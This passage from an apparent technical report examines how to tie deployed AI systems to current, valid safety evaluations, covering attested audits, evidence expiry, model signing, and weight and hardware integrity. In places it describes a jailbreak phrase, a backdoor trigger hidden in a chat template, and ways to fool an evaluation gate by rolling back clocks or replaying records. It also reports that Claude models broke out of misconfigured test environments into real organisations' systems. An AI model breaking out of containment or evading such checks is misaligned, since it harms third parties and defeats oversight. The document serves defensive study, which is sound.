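Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the digest and request the same version months later. *Silent Updates* takes this as proof that hosts could link evaluations to deployments if they wanted to. Replicate's practice is good evidence that the record-keeping is practical, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version the digest identifies.

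### Evaluation inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment could reduce the need for that trust. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the host's software never has. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so that a remote user can check what is running before sending any data.

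*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the check in more detail. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives its signing key. As the environment starts, each layer of software computes a digest of the next before handing over control. The chip signs these digests together with a random number that the verifier has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report. The verifier confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the digests with the expected ones. To know which software a digest stands for, somebody must also be able to rebuild the software from its source and get an identical file.

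Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such environments to link an evaluation to later answers. Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation**, which is optional. The provider loads its model into an environment that produces a smaller, lower-precision version and signs a statement linking the digests of the two.
2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor send encrypted files to a fresh environment, so neither has to show its files to the other. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement that links the digests of the model, the test code and the test data to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
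3. **Use.** Another environment fetches the statement from the log, loads the model and stops if the digest does not match. With each answer, the user receives a signed record that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

The check in the third step is a gate with an integrity condition, but the protocol sets no age limit and does not measure drift.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights reduced to four bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The enclave used ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. At the enclave's speed, a 150-token draft for one of the hospital's patients would take about 80 seconds, and 20,000 drafts a day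 would need 19 such machines running around the clock.

Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. The paper gives the overall cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its prices imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost ratio for the processors without an enclave.

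The preparation step also weakens the link between the evaluation and the system being served. The protocol lets a provider audit the smaller version and deploy the full model, on the grounds that one approximates the other. But the smaller version scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the version on the GPU. The researchers attribute the gap to precision and to how much text each version could process. A signed statement that one file came from another does not show that they behave alike, so a strict gate should require an evaluation of the version that answers users. The hospital would also have to extend the protocol to its prompt, filter and retrieval index, because the audit statement covers only the model and the tests.

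Newer hardware removes some of the prototype's limits. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that protected environments could not span several GPUs, but NVIDIA's Blackwell systems now encrypt the links between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found protected operation feasible on a single GPU, with a noticeable delay for users and somewhat lower throughput. The slowdown varied by model, so an operator would have to measure its own. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an average of about 1.2 seconds to verify a protected machine and its GPU, which is negligible for a gate that repeats the check every fifteen minutes.

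Trask and colleagues have since tested a proprietary model this way, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran it in a protected environment with an H100 GPU, on unpublished prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Google and the evaluators kept the model's weights and the prompts secret from each other. Some weaknesses remained: the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the hardware report. The team found legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle than computing costs.

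The design also shuts the environment down after the test. It can show which model the evaluators tested, but not that Google's public service runs the same one. To show that, Google would have to run the public service in such an environment too, as the third step of Attestable Audits requires.

### What a customer of a hosted model can check

If the hospital group used a hosted model instead of running one on its own servers, its gate could still check everything on the hospital's side but would have to rely on the provider for most of the rest.

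| Component | On the hospital's servers | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Digest of the files | Snapshot identifier, on the provider's word |
| Hospital's prompt, filter and retrieval index | Digest | Digest |
| Sampling settings | Digest | Digest of the settings it requests |
| Provider's own prompts and filters | None in use | No check |
| Serving software and routing | Digest | No check |

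The gate could refuse any response that did not carry the identifier of the snapshot the hospital had evaluated. This would detect an alias that had moved to a new snapshot, if the API returned the new snapshot's name. It would miss a new filter or a change in precision that left the identifier the same. In its signed statement, the hospital could link its own tests to the snapshot identifier. It could rarely do the same for the provider's published safety results, because most providers do not name the snapshot they tested.

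OpenAI's API has offered a more detailed signal, a field called `system_fingerprint` that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 readings of it between March and May 2026 by sending the same request repeatedly under six model names. Even dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different values. The most common value accounted for at most 18.8% of the readings for any model name, so a gate that required one value would have refused at least four requests in five.

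Many of these differences may be harmless, such as those caused by a request going to another group of servers. But OpenAI does not document exactly what the field means, so a customer cannot tell which differences matter. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

Without a usable digest, the customer can repeat its own tests and look for changes in the answers, using the statistical methods designed for hosted models, but its contract may restrict this. *Silent Updates* found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, mostly through clauses about competing products. Those clauses probably do not cover a hospital that tests its own service, but Cohere's terms also prohibit use for "any other benchmarking", and a hospital would be wise to get written permission first.

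## Setting and enforcing an expiry date for evaluations

If every digest matches, the hospital group knows it is running the system it tested on 1 September, but the test result may no longer hold in November. The recency condition addresses this with an age limit and a list of changes that invalidate the result, and someone has to choose both.

### Why a result stops counting

An evaluation can lapse because the system has changed, because something outside the system has changed, or because time has passed. Comparing the system with the manifest reveals changes to the system. Outside changes don't alter the files, so this check misses them, but they can invalidate a result just as completely.

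Suppose that in October a researcher publishes a phrase that makes the hospital's model ignore its instructions. The model had this weakness in September too, but none of the 299 test messages contained the phrase. The score of zero failures is still accurate for those messages, but it is a poor guide to the messages that may arrive now that anyone can look the phrase up.

Better elicitation has a similar effect. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and it matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators never found the prompt or tools that would bring it out. If somebody later finds them, the model's measured ability rises even though its weights haven't changed, and the old score is no longer reassuring. *The AI Evaluability Gap* adds that new abilities can surface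 when an operator connects a model to other tools, or simply through large-scale use. The operator's tests may then cover the wrong behaviours.

New users are a third kind of outside change. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that one finding can support the next only if both match in what was tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or if separate evidence bridges the difference. When the hospital opens its service to children's clinics, the population no longer matches, because a parent describing a baby's breathing writes a different message from an adult describing chest pain. Existing users also change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* gives the example of insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years and stop exercising their own judgement. If hospital staff check the drafts before sending them, they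 may catch fewer errors in the spring than they did in September.

Elapsed time does no damage by itself. An age limit stands in for all the outside changes that nobody noticed or recorded.

The expiry period should start on the day of the test, because a publication date can make an old evaluation look recent. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 papers and reports that tested generative AI. At publication, the newest model tested in each had been out for a median of 281 days, and 35 of the 40 included a model family that already had a successor. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had tested no model less than 455 days old. Only three of the 40 had clearly rerun their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the papers for variety and coded them alone, so the figures describe only this collection.

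Iacono also argues that claims go out of date at different speeds. A score or a refusal rate can change with the next release, while a finding about how staff use a tool may last for years. The hospital could therefore give each test its own expiry date. Iacono doesn't suggest any dates, though, and little other research would help the hospital choose them. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern, and only 14 focused mainly on whether results stay valid over time.

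### A simple model of decay

A short calculation shows what an age limit assumes. Suppose that invalidating events arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per day. The chance that none has happened by the time an evaluation is *a* days old is

$$P(a) = e^{-ra}$$

If events occur once every 90 days on average, the chance of one on any given day is about 1 in 90. The probability that an evaluation is still valid is therefore 89/90 after one day and (89/90)³⁰, or 72%, after 30 days, which matches the formula. The probability stays above a chosen level *c* until the evaluation reaches age *a* = −ln(*c*)/*r*. For 90%, that is 90 × 0.105, or about 9.5 days.

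| Age limit | Chance that the evaluation still holds on its last day | Average over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 days | 90% | 95% |
| 30 days | 72% | 85% |
| 90 days | 37% | 63% |

At this rate, the hospital's 90-day limit looks much too long. For an evaluation to have a 90% chance of still being valid on its 90th day, events would have to occur less than once every 854 days on average (about two years and four months). Where a law or company policy fixes the interval, the same calculation gives the event rate implied by that interval.

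The rate should include only events that the other checks would miss. If a changed digest or a drift measure stops the service at once, the age limit adds nothing. *Silent Updates* found about one release every 60 days for DeepSeek's alias. If releases came at random at that pace, a customer who tested the alias 90 days ago and never read the release notes would have about a 22% chance of still using the model they tested. A customer who fixed the version with a snapshot identifier could leave these releases out of the rate.

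The rate of invalidating outside changes is hard to estimate even with good records. If the hospital watched carefully for a year and saw none, the true rate could still be as high as one every 122 days, at 95% confidence. This bound is calculated in the same way as the earlier bound of 1 in 100 from zero failures in 299 messages. If the hospital wanted 90% confidence that an evaluation was still valid on its last day, it would therefore have to set a limit of about 13 days.

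In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah draw a curve of the same shape but warn against taking it literally, using it only as a heuristic for the idea that evidence ages. They argue that real decay is often sudden, for example when regulations shift or a competing system appears, and does not always run in one direction. They suggest that a more faithful model would let the decay rate vary in response to signals from the environment.

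The objection weakens the event model less than it first appears to, because that model also has each evaluation fail at a single moment. The smooth curve is an average over many possible histories. The assumption that events arrive at a constant rate is harder to defend. Attack methods probably arrive in bunches, because one published success prompts others to try variations. If the same number of events came in groups of three, with 270 days between groups on average, a 30-day-old evaluation would have an 89% chance of still being valid, instead of 72%. But after a group arrived, a gate that relied on the age limit could keep serving for up to 30 more days.

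The calculation can show that a limit is far too long, but it cannot justify a precise limit and does not replace recording events as they happen. Very short limits add work, since a 9.5-day limit means 38 evaluations a year, and they give an operator more chances to repeat a test until the system happens to pass.

### Letting evidence expire in parts

A gate that discards every result after any change will lose some results that the change could not have affected. As part of the R-BED method, Srivastava proposes an Evidence Validity Register that would cancel only the evidence that depends on what changed.

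Each entry in the register links a claim to the tests that support it. Its configuration pins identify the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources and other components tested. The hospital's manifest could supply most of these pins. The entry also lists an owner, the test conditions, the events that would invalidate it, a review date and, optionally, a hard expiry. On the review date, a person looks at the evidence again. After the hard expiry, the evidence no longer supports the claim. The hospital might set a review for 31 October and a hard expiry for 30 November, leaving a month to run new tests before the service stops. A permission to operate cannot outlast the earliest hard expiry among the evidence it relies on.

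Each entry declares which components it depends on, and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, somebody classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. The default effects are:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

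"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing permission until a stated deadline, but cannot support any new decision until someone reruns the test. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim.

Suppose the hospital has evidence from three tests: the emergency-message test, a test of whether drafts follow the treatment guidelines, and a test of the filter on a fixed set of prepared drafts. In October a technician adds the line about the vaccination clinic to the prompt, which counts as a patch. In November the group replaces the model with a newer one, which is a major change.

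| Evidence | Dependence on prompt and on model | After the prompt edit | After the model swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-message test | Critical for both | Review | Invalid |
| Guideline test | Relevant for both | No effect | Retest |
| Filter test | Peripheral for both | No effect | Review |

The prompt edit requires one review, whereas a strict comparison of digests would have stopped the service. The hospital can avoid any interruption by using the old prompt until the reviewer has signed. After the model swap, the hospital has to redo the emergency-message test from the beginning, but the filter test may still be valid.

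This works only if people classify changes correctly. The edit that let the model change a dose added four words to the prompt ("unless the patient asks"), and a hurried technician could classify it as a patch. A reviewer would still see the edit, because the emergency-message test depends critically on the prompt, but the guideline test would continue to count as current.

Missing dependencies are a more serious weakness. An entry that declares no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch. But an entry that lists the model and the prompt and omits the chat template stays valid when someone changes the template, which is where Su and colleagues hid their trigger. Srivastava treats such an omission as a defect in the record, but the register cannot detect it.

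Small changes can also add up. Fifty patches to a relevant component have no effect under the default table, even if together they rewrite the prompt. Srivastava does not model this problem but recommends a limit on cumulative change. The hospital could also compare each edited prompt with the one it tested in September, rather than with last week's version.

Srivastava calls the register a proposal that has not been empirically validated and describes the default table as illustrative. The only worked example is an invented assistant that handles refunds. Srivastava proposes to study, among other questions, whether teams could maintain such records at an acceptable cost.

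### When to evaluate again

*Silent Updates* approaches the problem from the provider's side. It proposes three triggers to replace vague legal terms such as "material change", each with its own consequence:

- **Capability:** a change moves benchmark scores or refusals past a threshold, or introduces a dangerous ability. The provider must run a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift:** answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold. The provider must update its documentation.
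- **Component:** the provider alters a system prompt, a filter, routing, tools or a similar part. It must disclose the change within a set time.

Under this scheme, a new line in a prompt does not by itself require a full evaluation, but the provider still has to run some tests to know whether a change has crossed the capability threshold. In practice, it would probably use a short standard set of tests to decide when the full evaluation is needed. *Silent Updates* gives its thresholds only as illustrations, and warns that providers might tune their systems to the standard set while behaviour shifts elsewhere. It suggests rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones.

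Aviation rules put the burden of proof on the manufacturer that applies for certification. Under the standard DO-330, manufacturers must qualify the software tools they use to develop and check aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises when they must qualify a tool again. If the tool, its requirements, its records, its required level of assurance and its operating environment are all the same, the earlier qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the qualification lapses unless the manufacturer shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the manufacturer must requalify it, using an impact analysis to determine which parts of the old qualification still hold. The decision depends on whether the change affects the link between the tool's outputs and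 the safety objectives they support, not on the size of the change.

Opening the hospital's service to children's clinics would be a change of environment, so the results would stop counting until the hospital had shown that they held for children. Under the register, the same results would remain valid unless somebody had listed new patient groups as an invalidating event. The aviation default is safer when people overlook a type of change, but it creates unnecessary work when a change turns out to be harmless.

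Zietsman offers aviation only as a structural analogy and relies on another author's description of the standard. In that description, a tool keeps its qualification indefinitely if neither the tool nor its environment changes. This makes sense when the manufacturer controls the tool's surroundings. But a public service cannot keep its patients or its attackers constant, so the hospital also needs an age limit.

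The table applies each scheme to the hospital. The entries are judgements, because none of the three schemes was written for a gate.

| Event | Evidence Validity Register | *Silent Updates* | DO-330, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination line added to prompt | Review of the emergency-message test | Disclosure | Impact analysis, then requalification of affected parts |
| Model swapped | Emergency-message result invalid | Full re-evaluation if a threshold is crossed | Requalification |
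| Children's clinics added | Depends on the events listed | No trigger | Invalid unless shown equivalent |
| New attack published | Depends on the events listed | No trigger | Unclear |
| 90 days pass | Expires if a hard expiry is set | No trigger | No effect |

### Showing that a statement is current

These rules all depend on the gate having the correct current date, the true date of the test, and an up-to-date record of whether anyone has withdrawn the result. An intruder or a careless operator could corrupt any of the three.

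The simplest way to get around an expiry date is to change the clock. On 1 December, anyone who can set the server's clock back a day can make the expired September evaluation valid again. The gate can make this harder by taking the time from several authenticated time servers, and by storing the latest time it has received and rejecting any earlier one. Running the gate on a separate machine, with different administrators from the service it controls, also helps.

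The evaluator writes the date in the signed statement, but a time-stamping authority can provide independent evidence. The evaluator sends it a digest of the statement, and the authority signs the digest together with the current time and returns both. This proves that the statement existed by that time, but not that the tests were recent, since an evaluator could run them in March and sign the results in September.

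To rule that out, the test has to include something nobody could have known in March. For example, the gate could issue a random number on the day of the test that determines which 299 messages the evaluator draws from a much larger pool. Nobody could then have produced a record with the right messages before the number was issued without running the whole pool. The hardware reports described earlier use a fresh random number in a similar way.

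The hardest case is a statement that was once valid. Suppose the clinical safety team finds on 20 October that its grading program counted blank drafts as correct, and withdraws the September result. An intruder who controls the network could keep sending the gate the records from 19 October, which all have genuine signatures.

The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates, addresses the same problem. An attacker who can't forge an update may still be able to hide one, leaving a computer running a version with a known flaw. The framework uses four main kinds of signed file. The root file lists the keys to trust. The targets file lists the available software with its digests. The snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file, and the timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. The timestamp file expires soon after it is signed, and the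 publisher regularly signs a new one even when nothing has changed.

If the hospital put its valid evaluation statements where the framework has software, the gate would do the following at each renewal:

1. Note the time, and use it for every expiry check in this round.
2. Check for a new root file, and accept one only if enough holders of both the old and the new keys have signed it.
3. Fetch the timestamp file. Refuse it if the signature is wrong, if it has expired, or if its version number is lower than the last one seen.
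4. Fetch the snapshot file that it identifies, and make the same checks.
5. Fetch the list of valid statements that the snapshot identifies, check it too, and look for a statement that matches the running manifest.

The version numbers stop an intruder from making the gate accept an older list, and the short expiry stops the intruder from keeping the gate on the current list indefinitely, because a gate that receives no new timestamp file will soon refuse to renew the lease. The framework also limits the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key has to be on a connected machine that signs automatically, but someone who stole it could only extend the life of an existing list. The keys that approve evaluations can stay offline. The gate still needs an accurate clock to enforce the expiry.

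The lifetime of the timestamp file determines how long a withdrawn evaluation can remain in use. If nobody interferes, the gate detects the withdrawal at the next renewal, within fifteen minutes and about 200 drafts. If an intruder freezes the records just after the hospital has signed a timestamp file that lasts a day, the service could run for another 24 hours and 15 minutes and produce about 20,200 drafts. A one-hour file would reduce that to about 1,040 drafts, but the service would then stop if the hospital's signing machine were down for little more than an hour.

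### Withdrawing a result after a faulty test

Several AI developers learned in the summer of 2026 that some of their safety tests had run in a misconfigured environment. The tests came from Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities before release. In these tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected.

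Anthropic started its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a separate escape from one of OpenAI's test environments. Out of 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about three months. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI of an incident with a similar cause. Meta confirmed another in August. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected.

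A gate in front of one of these models would have passed it, because the model had a matching digest, a recent evaluation and a genuine signature. An age limit would hardly have helped. A 90-day limit would have made the developer repeat an April test in July, quite possibly in the same faulty environment. Revocation is the only remedy for a result that was unsound from the start, and someone has to decide which results to revoke.

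The narrowest choice is to discard only the six runs, but every run on the misconfigured machines took place under conditions that differed from the recorded ones, even if the model never used the connection. This could raise a score if the model found useful help online, or lower it if the model wasted effort on a real website unrelated to the task. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three incidents. The number of doubtful results depends on which description is more accurate.

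Neither company's account establishes whether the earlier scores are still valid. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Those steps prevented further harm but did not change the earlier results. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's investigation may show how far the problem extended, but METR is investigating the incidents rather than the validity of past scores.

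Spot checks would probably not have revealed the fault. At a rate of 6 in 141,006, someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the break-ins. Checking whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much quicker, and Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

A commentary in SC Media proposes contract terms that would make revocation easier. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its network rules, the permitted targets, and the model and safeguards in use. It would notify customers of any material defect in an environment used for their tests, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. Customers could also ask which of their past runs had used the faulty configuration. These are one commentator's recommendations,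 but the records would take little effort to create during a test and can be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

A gate could use the same records automatically. If the hospital's signed statement included a digest of the test environment, the safety team could withdraw every affected result with one entry:

```
Revoke:       all results from test environment 2b7e...
Test dates:   1 August to 20 October 2026
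Reason:       grading program counted blank drafts as correct
Effect:       invalid at once
```

At the next renewal, the gate would refuse the lease because the September statement listed this environment. For a less serious defect, the team could set a deadline for a retest, as the Evidence Validity Register allows, and keep the service running in the meantime.

Test environments can also go out of date. In the best-documented incident, the made-up name of the target company matched a real web domain, which Irregular had missed in its initial check. Irregular now wants to recheck its environments before each run, because somebody may since have registered a domain that matches a fictional name. The hospital's emergency messages could go out of date too, for instance if one requires the draft to give a telephone number that has since changed. The signed statement should therefore include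 the date when somebody last checked the test itself.

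## Verifying that the model has not been altered

The integrity condition is easy to check for a prompt or a filter, because the files are small and the hospital group wrote them. The weights are harder to check because another organisation made them and the files are large. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. The files pass through the developer's servers, a public download site and the hospital's disks before they reach the GPUs that produce the drafts. Somebody could alter them at any of these points, and faulty hardware can alter them too.

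### How a developer signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for model signatures. The format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, works as follows:

1. The developer's signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, which means that it computes the file's digest. The folder usually contains configuration files as well as weights.
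2. The program lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and confirms that the expected person or company made it.
5. The software hashes the files again and compares each digest with the manifest. A single mismatch fails the whole model.

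The manifest is an in-toto statement, the same kind of record the hospital uses for its evaluation results. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on one of IBM's Granite models. Deleting a configuration file from the signed model causes verification to fail, even though the weights are unchanged.

Signing the whole list once is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, Red Hat points out, somebody could combine genuine files from different versions into a model the developer never released. The list also speeds up checking. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, notes that software can hash the files in parallel and split very large ones into portions.

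Like the hospital's own manifest, the signature protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when defenders sign the weights but not the templates and other text files that come with them. Signing the entire release, and checking all of it when the model is in use, prevents the attack. According to the paper, developers who share models on open download sites rarely do this because they expect users to edit the templates.

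### Stored keys and short-lived identities

Anyone can sign an altered model with their own key, and the signature will be valid. Checking the signature is therefore useful only if the user specifies whose signature to accept.

A developer can sign models with a stored key, a secret key kept for years, and publish the matching public key or a certificate. This method works on servers with no internet connection, which some hospitals require. But a thief who copies the secret key can sign malicious models until the developer notices and users stop accepting the key.

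Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need for a long-lived key. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The signing program signs with this key and records the signature and certificate in a public log. The certificate soon expires, but users can still verify the signature years later because the log entry shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

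If an intruder takes over the developer's account and signs a model, the log makes the signature public but cannot prevent it. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity that they do not recognise. Users who download the model before anyone notices are not protected.

A signature from the right developer can also be attached to the wrong model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* warns that an attacker who controls the storage could swap in an older version that has a known flaw, or a different model signed under the same identity. It recommends that the user's policy name the model and, where possible, the version. The hospital's gate is stricter because it accepts only files whose digests match those of the files the hospital evaluated. The developer's signature matters most at download, when the hospital has no manifest of its own. After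 the evaluation, the hospital can check the files against the manifest it signed.

### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can verify a model with a free command-line tool. Under the instructions, users download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the same NVIDIA service, so an intruder who took over that service could replace all three. A careful user would confirm the certificate once through another channel and keep a copy.

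IBM signs its Granite models with a short-lived identity, and its instructions specify both the IBM account that must have signed and the login service that authenticated the account. IBM warns that the feature is experimental and that changes may break existing uses.

Neither company reports how many users run the check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes verification of downloaded models as still mostly manual, although a Kubernetes operator can do it automatically before a service starts.

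### How long the check takes

The same paper reports how much time hashing adds to a 140 GB download. The test server took about 37 minutes to download the files from local storage. Hashing them during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash faster than the disk could write. Hashing them afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read everything back from a disk limited to 125 MiB a second.

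An older Sigstore benchmark timed the verification of a 14 GB model on two machines, running each test once. The last column of the table shows those times multiplied by ten.

| Method | Measured | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pass, slow disk | 140 GB in 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2 virtual processors | 14 GB in 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 48 virtual processors, work not split | 14 GB in 11.8 seconds | 2 minutes |
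| 48 virtual processors, work split | 14 GB in 1.8 seconds | 18 seconds |

The fastest result implies almost 8 GB a second, so the files were probably already in the machine's memory. A server that has to read them from disk would take longer.

With the slow disk, a full check takes longer than the fifteen-minute lease, so the service's permission would expire before the check finished. A disk that reads 156 MB a second would just meet the deadline, but it would be busy all day. It would be more practical for the hospital to hash the small files at every renewal, hash the weights whenever the service loads them, and run another full check each night.

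### From the disk to the GPU

An operator can check integrity when it stores the model file, when it loads it, and while the weights are in memory. A check on the stored file detects a bad download or a replacement on the public site. CoSAI recommends another check just before the software loads the model, because the file may have changed on the disk since the first check.

Files can be changed between being checked and being loaded, even if the delay is short. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes a design in which one program downloads and verifies the files and another loads them. A third program with write access to the same disk could change the files in between. Also, if the serving program crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes does not run the verification program again, so the server reloads the files unchecked. The hospital can reduce both risks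 by making the folder read-only, and can address them more fully by having the serving program hash the same bytes it loads.

Once a model is loaded, the GPUs work from their own copy of the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists ways to alter that copy, including software flaws that let an intruder write to GPU memory and malicious devices that access the memory directly. Hashing the file on disk again would not detect these changes, because the file would still be intact.

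To check the copy in use, software has to hash the weights in GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built a system, *Sentry*, that does this as a model loads. An ordinary digest is slow to compute because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them all at once on the GPU's processors. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeatedly, until one digest remains. The developer has to sign a digest computed in the same way, since this method gives a different value from an ordinary hash of the file.

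Sentry's fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on the main processor, depending on the model and the hash function. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that took up to 26 seconds to hash on the main processor. If the two figures belong to the same test, the GPU needed about a tenth of a second. At that rate, hashing the hospital's weights would take roughly two seconds of GPU time, so the hospital could easily run the check every fifteen minutes. This is a rough estimate, because Gan and Ghodsi tested only small models and designed Sentry to detect changes made before loading.

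### Hardware faults

Weights can also change without an attacker. The hospital's 140 GB of weights contain more than a trillion bits, and the effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.504 if its last bit flips, which is unlikely to matter. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the same weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin every answer that uses it. The load-time check runs before such an error occurs, so it doesn't catch it, and the error stays until the service reloads the model.

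The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores check bits alongside the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, so it needs an eighth more storage. It can correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two. GPUs built for data centres generally include some form of error correction, so the hospital would mostly need to make sure it was switched on.

Memory does not seem to be the weakest part of a GPU. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large computing system with three types of NVIDIA GPU. Memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by average time between errors. Many faults outside memory are hard to miss because they crash a program.

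Silent data corruption is more dangerous, because the hardware produces a wrong result and reports no error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or an invalid number. Others flipped bits, usually more than one. Error-correcting memory would not help if a circuit miscalculated, because it would store the wrong result unchanged.

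*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes such errors as infrequent but potentially serious. It studied faults injected during training, where one bad calculation can enter the weights and persist. In a running service, a single miscalculation may spoil only one answer, although a permanently damaged circuit can spoil many. It is hard to use simulated and injected faults to estimate how often the hospital's own GPUs would make such errors.

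Rehashing the weights detects altered weights but not faulty arithmetic. The gate can check the arithmetic with a reference computation, sending the model a fixed input and comparing the result with one recorded during the evaluation. One such test at each renewal would add 96 requests a day to the hospital's 20,000, or about 0.5%. If the model runs on several sets of GPUs, each set needs its own test.

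The comparison works best on the probabilities the model computes for each token, since a small error may not change the chosen token. It must also allow for small differences, because correct hardware can give slightly different numbers when a request is batched with different ones. A fault that affects only certain values or batch sizes can still go undetected, as Anthropic's compiler bug might have.

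### Remote attestation

An intruder who controls the program that computes the digests can defeat all these checks. Remote attestation, which the protected evaluations described earlier rely on, reduces this risk. The server's hardware signs a report of the software it loaded, and a gate on another machine can use that report to confirm that the software is approved.

The hardware's signed report does not automatically cover the model's weights. The approved software has to hash the weights as it loads them and have the hardware include the hash in a signed report. The gate can then confirm that a known program computed the hash and that the hash matches the manifest.

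Spoczynski and Melara assume that the person checking the report can trust the processor, the GPU and the secure connection between them to work as designed. That person must also trust the hash functions, the companies that issue certificates and the service that supplies the time, but no longer has to trust the server's main operating system, its storage, the network or other programs on the machine.

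An attacker could undermine the report by altering the hardware's built-in software, imitating the hardware, or extracting its secret key from small variations in power use or timing. Researchers have defeated protections of this kind when they had physical access to the machine. For the hospital, attestation is therefore more useful against a remote intruder than against someone with access to the server room. It also gives an outside inspector weaker assurance, because the hospital controls the building.

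Even a genuine report describes the software only as it was when it was loaded. If the approved program has a security flaw, an intruder may be able to take it over afterwards, and a new report based on the same measurements would not reveal this.

### Models that were unsafe before signing

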